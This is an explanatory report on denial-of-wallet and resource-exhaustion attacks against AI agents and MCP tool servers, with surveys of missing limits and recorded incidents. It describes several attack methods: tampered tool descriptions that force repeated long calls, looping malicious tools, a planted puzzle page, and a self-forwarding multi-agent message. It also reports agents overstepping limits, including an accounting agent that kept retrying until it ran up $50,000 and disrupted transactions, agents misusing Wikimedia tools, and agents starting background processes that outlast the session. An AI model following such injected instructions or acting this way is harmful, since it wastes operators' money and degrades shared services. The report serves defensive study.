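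### A server that always asks for another step

An attacker has to keep the agent working to exploit this growth. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a tampered tool server that withholds the correct answer until the model has completed a series of steps. The altered tool description instructs the model to include a step number and a long list of numbers in each call. The server requests another try if the model abbreviates the list, and the next step if the list is complete. The tool does almost no work, but the model has to write the list again for each call.

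The experiments measured how many tokens six models wrote in response to 464 queries from two tool-use benchmarks. The tampered server multiplied output by 65 to 658 compared with the original server. The attacked agents wrote an average of about 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per query. The limit of 16,384 tokens per reply didn't prevent this because the attack spread the text over several calls.

The model with the highest multiplier wrote the fewest tokens under attack. On one benchmark, Mistral Large went from 87 tokens per query to 57,255, the lowest average under attack of any model on either benchmark. Its multiplier was 658 because it normally wrote so little. Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens under attack, but its multiplier was the lowest, at 65, because it normally wrote more.

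The agent usually still completed its task. The rate at which it followed the long procedure and also answered correctly was 2 to 19 percentage points below the normal success rate. Two safety models that reviewed the full record of each session flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the long steps looked like a necessary part of using the tool.

The researchers refined the server's wording with an automated search, but hand-written versions also averaged about 33,000 to 71,000 tokens per query. An attacker can therefore cause much of the token use without the search.

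The attack also slowed the GPUs that ran the models, so a normal workload on the same machines ran at about half its usual speed. In the worst case, energy use rose from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours. An operator that runs its own model could therefore suffer denial of service. But the experiments used a simulator with prepared tool results, so they provide no evidence that the attack strains a real tool's backend.

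### Tools that send the agent in circles

Several tools can together produce a loop even if each one does something trivial. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, built 14 malicious tools. Some prompt the agent to repeat a check, some send it through stages of review and then back to the first stage, and some add side tasks. Each result recommends a next call that looks reasonable on its own.

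The researchers added these tools to the 44 normal tools of Qwen-Code, a coding assistant, and gave it seven programming problems that every model could solve without them. They ran each setup five times and counted both input and output tokens:

| Model | Without malicious tools | With malicious tools | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 |
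| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 |

MiniMax-M2 had the highest multiplier, but GLM-4.6 used about five times as many tokens. MiniMax-M2's average running time rose from 82 seconds to almost 38 minutes.

On one problem, GLM-4.6 used 971 times as many tokens as normal. The most extreme runs stopped only when they used up their computing budgets, and they produced no answer. Sessions could last up to 1,000 turns, so a stricter limit would have made the multipliers smaller.

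In a simpler agent with 100 normal tools, the same 14 tools raised token use by up to 14.6 times. Most models answered science questions about as accurately as before, so someone who monitored only those answers would have missed the attack. Performance on programming problems fell much more, and three models solved fewer than 10% of them. Unlike the tampered server, these loops often made the agent fail its task.

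Lee and colleagues also tried suppressing the words models tend to use when they start second-guessing themselves. This can shorten the reasoning at each step, but the loops still raised token use by up to 15.4 times because the agent kept making calls.

Almost a quarter of the coding assistant's tools were malicious, which is a lot for an operator to install by accident. The study doesn't show how much damage one malicious tool would do among 44 normal ones.

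### The same trick in a working assistant

Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) tested a similar attack in *Clawdrain* and found much smaller multipliers. Their target was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that users extend with skills, which are packages of instructions and code. The researchers wrote a malicious skill that used the same method as Zhou and colleagues' server, and asked the assistant for the latest BBC headline. The assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with real billing.

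With the normal skill, the session used about 28,000 tokens of context. The malicious skill raised this to about 125,000 tokens with a short list of numbers and 190,000 with a longer one. The assistant still found the headline. Dong and colleagues report these increases as about 6 and 7 times, but the first is closer to 4.5 times by their token counts.

The assistant partly defeated the attack by accident. When the skill required a list of 1,000 numbers, the model made mistakes and had to repeat it. On the third attempt, it wrote a one-line program to generate the list and reused the saved result. Each later call required only about 30 tokens of output. The simulated agents couldn't do this because they had access only to the malicious tool.

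The most demanding version failed but used the most resources. After several rejected lists, the model treated the skill as faulty. It then tried the normal skill, searched the web, stopped processes that seemed stuck and returned to the original service. The session used about 249,000 tokens, 9 times the normal amount, and lasted more than 11 minutes without producing the headline. An attack's success rate can therefore be a poor measure of the resources it uses.

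These results come from one model and one question, so they don't establish a typical multiplier for deployed agents. But they show that extra tools can reduce resource use by giving the model a shortcut, or increase it by giving the model more things to try.

Dong and colleagues describe two other ways a skill could increase token use, though they didn't measure them. OpenClaw includes the instructions of every enabled skill in every model call, even if the user never needs that skill. An extra 1,000 tokens of instructions would add 50,000 tokens to a 50-call session. A skill can also run on a schedule, when nobody might be watching. If the ordinary headline request ran every ten minutes, its 28,000 tokens would add up to about 4 million a day.

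### A multiplier of 14,293 and a bill of $3.40

The largest multiplier in these studies comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran 243 sessions with six families of models, covering both attacks and normal tasks. Besides the basic attack described earlier, which used padding and a cue to continue, they tested tools that changed the format of their results, tools that returned small results at first and larger ones later, and tools that kept reporting low confidence so that the agent would request another page.

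The measure is the total number of input tokens in a session divided by the number in its first prompt. One session with Mistral Large reached 14,293. But normal sessions also scored high, with a median as high as 55 for one model family and a score of 209 in one GPT-4o session.

A short first prompt can produce a huge multiplier. The 50-call session from the first example has a multiplier of 663 (1,325,000 input tokens divided by the 2,000 in its first prompt). If the first prompt had only 100 tokens, the session would use slightly fewer tokens in total, but its multiplier would be 12,300.

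The dollar figures are more modest. Zhang and colleagues had usable prices for 69 attack sessions and nine normal ones. The attack sessions cost an average of 82 cents at list prices, and the most expensive cost $3.404. The normal sessions cost an average of 1.4 cents, and the most expensive cost 2.5 cents. The normal sessions involved a different task, so the ratio of the averages is only a rough measure of the attack's effect.

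An individual might barely notice a charge of $3.40, but a busy service could lose a lot of money. If 10,000 sessions a day used a tool that an attacker controlled, and each session cost 82 cents, the daily bill would be $8,200.

The attacks did far less damage when they couldn't prolong the session. Zhang and colleagues compared normal and padded sessions that all had four turns and completed the same kind of task. The most effective attack raised the cost by 25% with one provider and 31% with another. An attack that started small and grew later cost within half a percent of a normal session.

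This is consistent with the formula. In a four-call session with a first prompt of 2,000 tokens, doubling every 1,000-token result raises total input by only 43%, because the padding is resent only a few times before the session ends. In the larger set of sessions, the average number of turns correlated strongly with the multiplier (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly).

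How long a session lasts depends partly on the model. All nine of the simplest attacks on Llama 3.3 ended within two turns, and their median multiplier was slightly below that of normal sessions. Attacks on the same model that began with small results had an average multiplier of 386. Most of the models in this study are now old, and newer ones may detect a pointless loop sooner or follow a long procedure more closely.

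Zhang and colleagues also reran 12 tasks under different rules for handling the history, and found that keeping full tool results cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them. The section on budgets covers the defence they built and the information such rules can lose.

### Why the multipliers can't be ranked

The four studies count different tokens and use different baselines:

| Study | Tokens counted | Baseline | Test environment | Highest reported multiplier |
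|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Output | Same queries with the original server | Simulator with prepared tool results | 658 |
| Lee and colleagues | Input and output | Same problems without the malicious tools | Coding assistant | 142, averaged over seven problems |
| Dong and colleagues | Total session context | Same question with the normal skill | Working OpenClaw installation | About 9 |
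| Zhang and colleagues | Input | First prompt of the same session | Test harness with six model families | 14,293 |

These differences alone can change a multiplier greatly. Suppose the 5-call session from the first example is normal, the 50-call session is an attack, and the model writes 100 tokens per call in both. The attack's bill is the same however the multiplier is calculated, but the multiplier is 10 if we count only output tokens, about 65 if we count input and output together, and 663 if we divide the attack's total input tokens by the number in its first prompt.

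The studies also differ in their models, tasks and limits on session length. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the attacks by Zhou and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues as related work rather than ranking them against their own. They also note that neither team has published its original code, which makes it hard to run all the attacks under the same conditions.

Money spent per task and the time each machine is busy are more useful to an operator than any of these ratios, because a 658-fold increase from 87 tokens may cost less than a fivefold increase from hundreds of thousands.

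### Longer reasoning, borrowed work and circulating messages

An attack can also make each step take longer without adding many calls. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) plants text that leads an agent to open a web page the attacker controls. The page contains a hard puzzle and instructions that encourage lengthy reasoning for the rest of the task. In a shopping test with Llama 3.1 70B, the time per task rose from 30 to 325 seconds and the model wrote 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens. It still completed about 96% of tasks correctly.

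Getting the agent to open the page was the harder part. The planted text succeeded in 89% to 95% of cases when the researchers had full access to the model's internals, and in 39% to 58% with two older commercial models that they could only query. The slowdown figures include only cases where the agent opened the page, so they overstate the average effect of an attempted attack.

Other attackers may want the victim's computing power for themselves. *LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind the 14,293-fold result) studies a tool that inserts unauthorised work into the results of legitimate calls. The agent does this work alongside the user's task, and the victim pays for both. The attacker has a reason to keep the extra load small, because a sudden jump in the bill could lead the victim to notice and stop the attack.

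Loops can also run between agents. *Mobius Injection* describes a single message that instructs each agent to process it and pass it on, with no stopping condition. The message changes as it circulates, and each agent can make it longer and add to the computation needed to read it.

The damage from such a message depends on how many copies each agent sends. If every agent forwards it to one other, only one copy circulates, but if each forwards it to two, the tenth round produces 1,024 copies. An agent that ignores the message ends that branch, so the attack needs most recipients to forward it.

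Agents can fall into loops without an attacker. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that deployed agents with access to email, chat and files got stuck in conversations that used up resources. They also readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes that had no stopping condition and could outlast the conversation.

### Which costs reach the tool's backend?

Repeated calls raise the load on a tool's backend only in proportion to their number. If an agent runs the ordinary 0.1-second restaurant search 50 times, the searches use 5 seconds of worker time, spread over several minutes. Matching one oversized 60-second search would take 600 ordinary ones. If the agent made those one at a time, with the prompt and result sizes from the first example, and the host never shortened the history, the model would read more than 180 million tokens. At $2 per million, that would cost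 the agent operator about $363, while the searches would occupy one of the restaurant server's workers for a total of one minute.

However, if each ordinary call is expensive, the calls can cost much more than the tokens the model uses to make them. Fifty 8-second video clips at $3.20 each cost $160, while the tokens the model reads to order them might cost only $2.65. Database queries can also add up. In the simulated food delivery company described earlier, one run cost $11.36 despite a cap on each query.

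Parallel calls shift the burden towards the backend. A model can request many tool calls in one reply, and the host may send them all at once. MITRE lists excessive query fan-outs of this kind among the ways to make an agent waste resources. If an agent makes 50 searches in parallel, the host calls the model only twice, before and after the searches. With the same prompt and result sizes, the model reads 54,000 tokens, which cost about 11 cents. But if each search takes 2 seconds, the 50 searches occupy all eight of the restaurant server's workers for about 12 seconds.

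The experiments offer little evidence about this kind of backend load. In the attack by Zhou and colleagues, the repeated calls go to the attacker's own server, which only checks a list and sends a short reply. Zhang and colleagues ran their tool inside the test program, so no separate backend could slow down. In the failed OpenClaw run, the assistant used web search and other services, but Dong and colleagues measured tokens and time, not the load on those services.

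## How common are missing limits, and what harm has been recorded?

Missing limits seem to be common in published MCP tools, but most surveys have checked tool definitions and source code rather than running services. Agents have accidentally caused at least one very large bill, and they may have contributed to a four-day outage of a public database. Criminals have deliberately run up even larger AI bills, but they used stolen passwords and keys, not extreme parameter values.

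### Tools with a risky parameter

Priya and colleagues collected the definitions of 937 tools on 56 widely used MCP servers and reviewed each one by hand. They counted a tool as risky if at least one parameter, such as a number of records or an image resolution, could lead to excessive resource use. By this test, 441 of the tools (47%) were risky.

The servers came from a public directory, the OpenTools MCP Registry, and had uses including cloud administration, databases, web search, payments and office software. Priya and colleagues chose them for a variety of data types, not at random, so the 47% may not hold for MCP tools in general. The servers averaged 17 tools each, and a few large ones could have shifted the result considerably. Risky tools average about eight per server, so if they are spread fairly evenly, well over 47% of servers have at least one.

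The labels describe what a parameter could do without checks on its value. Priya and colleagues worked from the published definitions and assumed that the tools lacked robust checks, so a tool whose code rejects large values could still count as risky.

### Servers with resource-exhaustion flaws

A 2025 scan by the security vendor Enkrypt AI found resource-exhaustion flaws in 15% of 1,000 MCP servers, Priya and colleagues report. A single malicious request could bring down some of these servers. Other flaws included returning long lists without splitting them into pages, loops that used ever more memory, and memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. A leak can crash a server that receives only ordinary requests, so the 15% doesn't measure how many servers are vulnerable to oversized requests.

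Priya and colleagues don't describe how Enkrypt chose the servers or whether it ran them to confirm the flaws. Enkrypt also has a commercial interest in finding problems. The figure justifies further investigation, but it's weak evidence of how many servers an attacker could overload.

The scan's main example was a server that lets agents control Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on a group of machines. Three of the server's parameters had no limits: the number of copies of a program to run, the timeout, and the label selector, which sets the items a command applies to.

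Suppose a shop runs three copies of its website, each reserving 2 GB of memory. If an agent asks for 3,000 copies, the copies need 6,000 GB in total. On a fixed group of machines, Kubernetes starts as many copies as fit, which may leave no room for other programs. If the group grows automatically, the shop pays for the extra machines. The copies keep running after the tool call ends, so the cost continues until someone reduces the number of copies.

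### Repositories with a safeguard

Zhang and colleagues looked for protections instead of flaws. They searched public code repositories for MCP servers and for transports, the software that carries messages between clients and servers. They counted four kinds of safeguard:

- a limit on the tokens in a prompt
- a check for sudden growth in the conversation history
- a limit on repeated tool calls
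- a limit on spending

Their first search covered 3,830 repositories but usually only one file from each. Two researchers checked every match and confirmed a safeguard in 71 repositories, or 1.9%. They then drew 100 repositories at random and searched all the code in the 95 that were still public. They found a safeguard in 17 of these, or 17.9%. Only one repository limited spending, and none had all four kinds of safeguard.

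The second result is much more reliable. The typical repository in the random sample had 26 code files, and the first search missed the safeguards in 16 of the 17 repositories. A quick scan of a project's main file can therefore make missing limits look far more common than they are.

With only 95 repositories, the true share could plausibly be from 11.5% to 26.8%. None of the repositories had all four safeguards, but the true share that do could still be as high as about 3%. Each repository also counts equally, regardless of how many people use its software.

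It's also unclear how many of these safeguards an MCP server should have. Zhang and colleagues argue that all four belong in the host, because only the host can access the whole conversation and control whether the model is called again. The maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit closed their report of the problem, replying that limiting what goes back to the model is the host application's job. A server without these safeguards may therefore be following the usual division of work. To find out how many agents lack them, researchers would have to audit hosts.

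The four safeguards also don't include a limit on parameter values. A restaurant server that refuses any radius above 50 miles might lack all four and still be well protected against the 500-mile search.

### What the surveys measured

| | Priya and colleagues | Enkrypt AI | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample** | 937 tools on 56 widely used servers | 1,000 servers | 95 randomly chosen public repositories |
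| **What they counted** | Tools with a parameter that could cause excessive use | Servers with resource-exhaustion flaws | Repositories with a limit on tokens, history growth, tool calls or spending |
| **Result** | 441 tools (47%) | 15% of servers | 17 had at least one safeguard, 1 limited spending, 0 had all four |
| **Method** | Reading tool definitions | A vendor's scan | Searching all the source code and checking matches by hand |
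| **What the result could miss** | Limits inside the server's code | Unclear, because the method is known only second-hand | Limits in deployment settings, and in hosts |

The percentages can't be combined into one estimate because the surveys measure different things. A server with a risky parameter and no spending limit could count as a problem in two of the surveys but not in the third, if a scanner recognised no resource-exhaustion flaw in it.

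### Why a risky parameter doesn't prove that a service is vulnerable

The 500-mile search can overload a restaurant service only if several conditions hold, one of which is that the server accepts the value. A developer may have left the maximum out of the published schema but enforced it in the code, in which case the agent receives an error and the database never runs the search.

The value must also reach the backend system that processes the request. If the restaurant server buys its data from a mapping company, that company may set its own limit, such as the 50 km maximum in Google's nearby search. The tool's definition would then look risky, even though the provider would refuse every extreme call.

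Even if the requested radius reaches the backend, the work may not grow much. A database can search 200 restaurants almost instantly, whatever the radius, and a spatial index can keep the work small in a larger database.

Operators can add limits when they install the software, too. A Kubernetes administrator can set a quota on the total memory that one team's programs may reserve. Kubernetes would then stop creating the 3,000 requested copies once they reached the quota, even though the MCP server itself has no limit. Zhang and colleagues note that their audit doesn't cover controls that exist only in deployment settings.

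Finally, someone other than the sender has to bear the harm. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer and serve only that user, so an extreme request may freeze the computer but doesn't deny service to anyone else. The same code on a shared company server could stop work for hundreds of people.

Few risky places in code turn out to be exploitable when researchers test them. In the AgentDoS tests, Luo and colleagues confirmed vulnerabilities in fewer than 2% of the risky places, yet most of the agents had at least one vulnerability. The rate could differ for the 441 risky tools, because AgentDoS tested agent applications, not MCP servers.

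A tool without an obviously risky parameter isn't necessarily safe either, as the flaw in AutoGPT's news-feed component showed.

A better survey would install a random sample of servers with realistic data and settings, raise each parameter step by step, and measure when other users' requests start to fail. None of the three surveys did this. Priya and colleagues ran such a test on one server they had built (see the section on parameter caps).

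### An accounting agent's $50,000 bill

An agent at a global financial-services company ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in less than an hour, with no attacker involved. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, originally reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for the security press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) summarises the incident in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

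The company used the agent to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger and let it read and change the billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value (null normally marks a field as empty), and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person for help. According to Churchill, it made more than 15,000 expensive API calls and disrupted live business transactions.

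These figures work out to about $3.30 per call, almost as much as the most expensive attack session that Zhang and colleagues priced. Ordinary web searches cost a cent or two each, so 15,000 of them would have cost a few hundred dollars. The agent must therefore have used an expensive service or sent it large jobs, but Churchill doesn't identify the API or the parameters.

The agent also averaged more than four calls a second. A model usually needs longer than a quarter of a second to read a result and choose its next step, so the agent probably sent many calls in parallel or ran code that made them in a loop. The speed could also explain why nobody stopped it sooner. If someone had noticed the problem after ten minutes, the agent would already have made about 2,500 calls and run up about $8,000 in charges.

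This case is good evidence that an agent can cause serious financial harm without an attacker. It's weaker evidence about the harm from oversized requests, because the number of calls clearly mattered and the size of each one is unknown. The company is anonymous, so outsiders can't check the bill or find out which limits it had.

### The Wikidata outage of May 2026

Wikidata is a free database of facts run by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia. Like the map service Overpass, its query service lets anyone search a shared database and relies largely on donations. Some queries take far more computing work than others.

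On 7 May 2026, automated scrapers began to overload the Wikidata query service. The database slowed down, and queries from many users timed out. The database then started rejecting requests from Wikimedia's update program, which copies new facts into the query service, so the service fell further and further behind Wikidata. *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public issue tracker, contains the engineers' account.

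The delay affected Wikidata editors who weren't using the query service, because Wikidata slows down requests to its main site when the query service falls too far behind. This protection gives the updates time to catch up and normally keeps the two systems consistent.

Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) gives further details from Wikimedia's incident report. The outage lasted almost 95 hours. At its worst, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers answered queries with data more than 20 hours old. The answers from those servers looked normal, so users may not have realised that anything was wrong.

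### Why the engineers missed a scraper

The engineers limited the heaviest users on Friday 8 May, but the outage continued through the weekend. They had identified these users from a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites. On Monday, they examined the query service's own logs and found a scraper that the sample had missed. Once they blocked it, the rate of timeouts returned to normal.

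A sample like this is good at finding clients that send many requests, but it can miss clients that send fewer, heavier ones. Suppose a scraper sends 10,000 queries in a day and each takes 30 seconds to process. Those queries would keep three or four database workers busy all day, but the sample would contain only about 78 of them, mixed in with traffic to Wikipedia and every other Wikimedia site. This is only a possible explanation for why the scraper was missed, because the engineers' account doesn't give the number or size of its queries.

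Novaknown reports that the limits also affected legitimate users and that Wikimedia later lifted them. During an earlier outage in January, an engineer hastily blocked a group of clients and cut off a user whose program made only two requests an hour.

### Did OpenAI's agents cause the outage?

On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation stated that agents operated by OpenAI had used its sites without authorisation. According to Greig (2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*), the agents made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries, which may have contributed to the May outage.

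The evidence for that last step is limited. In their account from May, the engineers blame scrapers without naming anyone. Novaknown notes that Wikimedia hasn't said whether OpenAI's agents were the scraper that the sample missed. The number of queries isn't enough to tell either, because their effect depends on how much work each one required and how many arrived at once.

News reports also differ in how confidently they link the agents to the disruption. *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Business Standard, opens by calling the agents "possibly tied" to the disruption but later reports that they seemed to have triggered it. "Possibly tied" fits the other accounts better.

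OpenAI told Reuters it appreciated Wikimedia's findings and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity. Two days after the statement, OpenAI said it had so far found no confirmation of a link between its agents and the outage, according to the Russian state news agency РИА Новости (*OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia*, 2026).

The service was also fragile before May. Novaknown reports that it depends on database software whose developers abandoned it in 2018. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) describes an earlier overload, in which engineers saw no blatantly abusive traffic with their usual tools and had to search the database logs. A stronger service might have handled the May traffic without failing. That doesn't make the scrapers harmless, but we can't use the outage to estimate how much load they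 would put on a typical backend.

Wikimedia believes that some agents also misused a citation tool, editing it to fetch data from other websites through it, and that others tried to use a note-taking tool the same way. These actions suggest that the agents were trying to get information. Nothing in the reports suggests that the agents, or anyone at OpenAI, were trying to overload the query service.

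There may be more such cases. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it calls "misaligned agent activity", according to Novaknown. OpenAI's criteria include making a service less available, but they also cover other activity, so far fewer organisations may have had an outage.

### Attackers with stolen credentials

Attackers do run up companies' AI bills, mainly by using stolen credentials. In *LLMjacking*, criminals take over a company's access to language models and use it at the company's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that victims have received cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars for fraudulent use. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases. The victims included banks and other financial companies,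 retailers, technology firms and transport companies on several continents.

These attackers call the model directly with the victim's credentials, so they don't need to manipulate an agent. A parameter cap on the victim's tools therefore wouldn't stop them, though a spending limit on the account might.

| | Accounting agent | Wikidata outage | LLMjacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acted** | The company's own agent | Scrapers, possibly including OpenAI's agents | Criminals with stolen credentials |
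| **What they used** | An expensive API, over 15,000 times | A public database query service | Language models on the victim's account |
| **Harm** | About $50,000 and disrupted transactions | Timeouts and outdated answers over almost four days | Over $100,000 in a day in some cases |
| **Intent to cause the harm** | None | None known | Criminals knowingly spent the victim's money |
| **Role of extreme parameter values** | Unknown | Unknown | None needed |

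None of these is a confirmed attack that used an oversized parameter, which is consistent with MITRE's "Feasible" rating for attacks that push agents into resource-intensive tool calls.

### Why such attacks might be rare or go unnoticed

Money is probably one reason attackers prefer stolen credentials. A thief can sell access to a language model on underground markets or use it for other work. Someone who makes a restaurant server search a 500-mile circle gets nothing to sell. Overloading a backend therefore appeals mainly to people who want to harm the victim, such as a competitor, an extortionist or a disgruntled user.

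The attack sessions that Zhang and colleagues priced may also take more effort to cause the same loss than oversized calls to an expensive tool. The sessions cost victims an average of 82 cents each, so an attacker would need about 122,000 of them to cause $100,000 in charges. An hour of 4K video from Veo 3.1 costs $2,160, so 47 requests for an hour of video would be enough if nothing stopped them.

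But attacks could also go unrecognised, because the call comes from a legitimate agent with valid credentials and its effects look like a slow database or an unusually busy day. The operator may see only that other users' requests time out, or learn of the cost when the bill arrives. Even Wikimedia, which publishes detailed accounts of its outages, took almost five months to publicly link the May traffic to OpenAI's agents, using its own investigation and research by three outside groups. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, expressed concern about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity", as Novaknown reports. Smaller operators may never find out who sent a damaging request, or whether the sender meant any harm.

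## Why is abuse hard to tell from a legitimate large request?

A server can check whether a tool call is valid, but not why someone sent it. An ambulance planner in a rural district may need to ask a map service for every clinic within 50 km of a village, because the nearest hospital is 40 km away. An attacker trying to overload the service can send the same call, so checking the call's text cannot tell the two apart.

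Checking the user's prompt for malicious intent doesn't help much either. Luo and colleagues note that some developers instruct their agents to inspect code for malicious intent before running it. Such a check can catch a command that deletes a database, but there is nothing for it to detect in a request to download and summarise a file. Attackers often need prompt injection to get a forbidden command past the model, while an oversized request can succeed without it.

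The sender's history is sometimes more useful. A planner who runs the same search every Monday looks different from a new account that runs it 200 times in a minute. But a single oversized call leaves almost no history, and if hidden text prompted the agent to make the call, the history belongs to an innocent user.

The planner's search and the attacker's search put the same load on the backend. The operator could keep the service running by refusing both, but intent matters because the operator also wants to serve the planner. It therefore has to decide which large requests justify their load, and the information it needs is spread across several parties.

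### Who can see what

The table shows the path of one call from the user to a company that sells data to the tool server. This is a typical setup, but operators who build the connections themselves can share more information.

| | Purpose | Parameters | Real cost of the call | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User** | Knows it | Only if the host displays them | Rarely | Own bill, usually afterwards |
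| **Host** | Has the conversation, which may state it | All | Model tokens, but not the backend's work | Model spending for the session |
| **Gateway** | No | Yes, if it reads the body of the call | Only with an estimate from elsewhere | Number of calls to the servers behind it |
| **Tool server** | No | Those for its own tools | Its own work, during and after the call | Its own costs only |
| **Paid provider** | No | Those the tool server passes on | Its own work and price | The tool operator's account, but usually not which agent caused the charges |

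Part of this split is deliberate. One of Model Context Protocol's design principles is that servers should not be able to "see into" each other. This limits what a malicious server can see, but it also means that a video server can't detect that the same agent has just ordered large jobs from three other servers. Since the July 2026 revision, each request has also been self-contained, so to add up the work of one session, a server has to track the user or issue its own session identifier.

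Zhang and colleagues argue for putting spending controls in the host. Their argument is convincing for the model bill but less so for the backend, because the host has no information about whether a 50 km search takes 20 milliseconds or a minute.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the new revision documents a way to attach trace identifiers to calls, so that operators can match records from the host, the server and the services behind it. This could help an investigator find out afterwards which agent caused a slow query, but a trace identifier doesn't record how many resources a call uses or why the agent made it.

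Even complete sharing wouldn't settle the question of purpose. An attacker can simply type that the search is for ambulance planning.

### Labels that describe risk but not cost

MCP lets developers attach hints about a tool's behaviour, called annotations. Four of them are yes-or-no values: whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). None of them covers how many resources a call uses.

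Accurate annotations can even reduce the scrutiny an expensive search gets. A developer would correctly mark the restaurant search as read-only and safe to repeat, since it doesn't change any data. A client may then skip the confirmation dialog because the search is read-only, and retry it after a failure because it is marked safe to repeat. But an automatic retry of a 500-mile search doubles the load.

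A developer could add a private field for a tool's resource use, but ordinary clients ignore fields they don't recognise. A shared field would help only if clients trusted the server that filled it in. The protocol requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a malicious server could claim that a very resource-intensive tool uses few resources.

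### How well can anyone predict the cost?

The amount of computing a call requires often depends on data that the call doesn't contain, though a database such as BigQuery can sometimes estimate it in advance. Estimates for a whole agent task are much less accurate.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. The models' forecasts of their token use were consistently too low and correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most.

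Expert estimates of a problem's difficulty did not reliably predict token use either. Among problems that experts expected a developer to solve in under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Unusually high token use is therefore weak evidence of abuse. In the high-token runs, agents also viewed and edited the same files many times, which could look much like the looping attacks described earlier.

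Forecasts improve once the work has started. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a median error of 161% when a new task's token use was predicted from four other tasks, without running the new one. One cheap trial run was enough to calibrate the estimate for other versions of the same task. *TokenCast* (2026) updates its forecast of the remaining tokens while the agent works. Both methods cost some money before they give a useful answer, and both predict the model bill, not the load on a tool's backend. A map service could try a search with a small radius first, but the load from a small circle in the countryside is a poor guide to the load from a large one that includes a city.

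### Tools that run code

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish, so no procedure can predict the running time of every program.

No procedure can give a maximum running time for any program and be correct for every program that finishes. If a gateway had such a procedure, it could run a program for the maximum time, and a program still running after that would never finish. The gateway would then have solved the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable.

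The proof rules out a method that works for all programs, but many individual programs are easy to predict. A tool can also accept only a restricted language in which every program finishes, though a program may still run for a long time. For example, a one-line program that counts to a trillion takes about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second.

### Limits that need no prediction

Fixed limits on tools can contain the harm even when an operator can't predict what a request will do. A 60-second timeout stops a long-running program whether or not it would ever have finished, and a maximum radius applies whatever the purpose of the search. But these limits also stop some legitimate work.

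Zhang and colleagues measured this loss when they tested spending controls. A limit of five consecutive rounds of tool calls interrupted all 60 runs of legitimate workflows that needed 8 to 12 steps. In another test, a fixed budget of 10 cents let the agent complete 13 of 24 tasks but stopped nine others after each had passed nine of its ten checkpoints. The operator would have paid for nearly all the work on those nine tasks without getting a finished result.

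A ten-cent budget would have seemed generous beforehand, because the most expensive normal task in the same researchers' earlier sessions cost 2.5 cents. The agent completed 22 of the 24 tasks when its budget could rise to 16 cents as it made verified progress, though the higher limit alone may explain the improvement.

Raising a limit for legitimate users also raises it for attackers. If the map service allows 50 km for the ambulance planner, an attacker can request 50 km too. The next two sections cover how operators choose such limits and how well the limits work.

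### Why most alarms would be false

Instead of refusing every large request, an operator could try to detect the abusive ones. This works poorly if abuse is rare. Suppose that one call in 10,000 is abusive, and that a detector catches 95% of abusive calls and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million calls:

- 100 are abusive, and the detector flags 95 of them
- 999,900 are legitimate, and the detector flags 9,999 of them

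The detector raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are correct, or about 0.9%. The result depends heavily on how common abuse is:

| Abusive calls | Correct alarms per million calls | False alarms per million calls | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

These rates are illustrative, because none of the studies cited here measured how often agents' calls are abusive.

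Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the detector in the last row caught all 100 abusive calls, that share would still be only 1%. To raise it to about half, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%.

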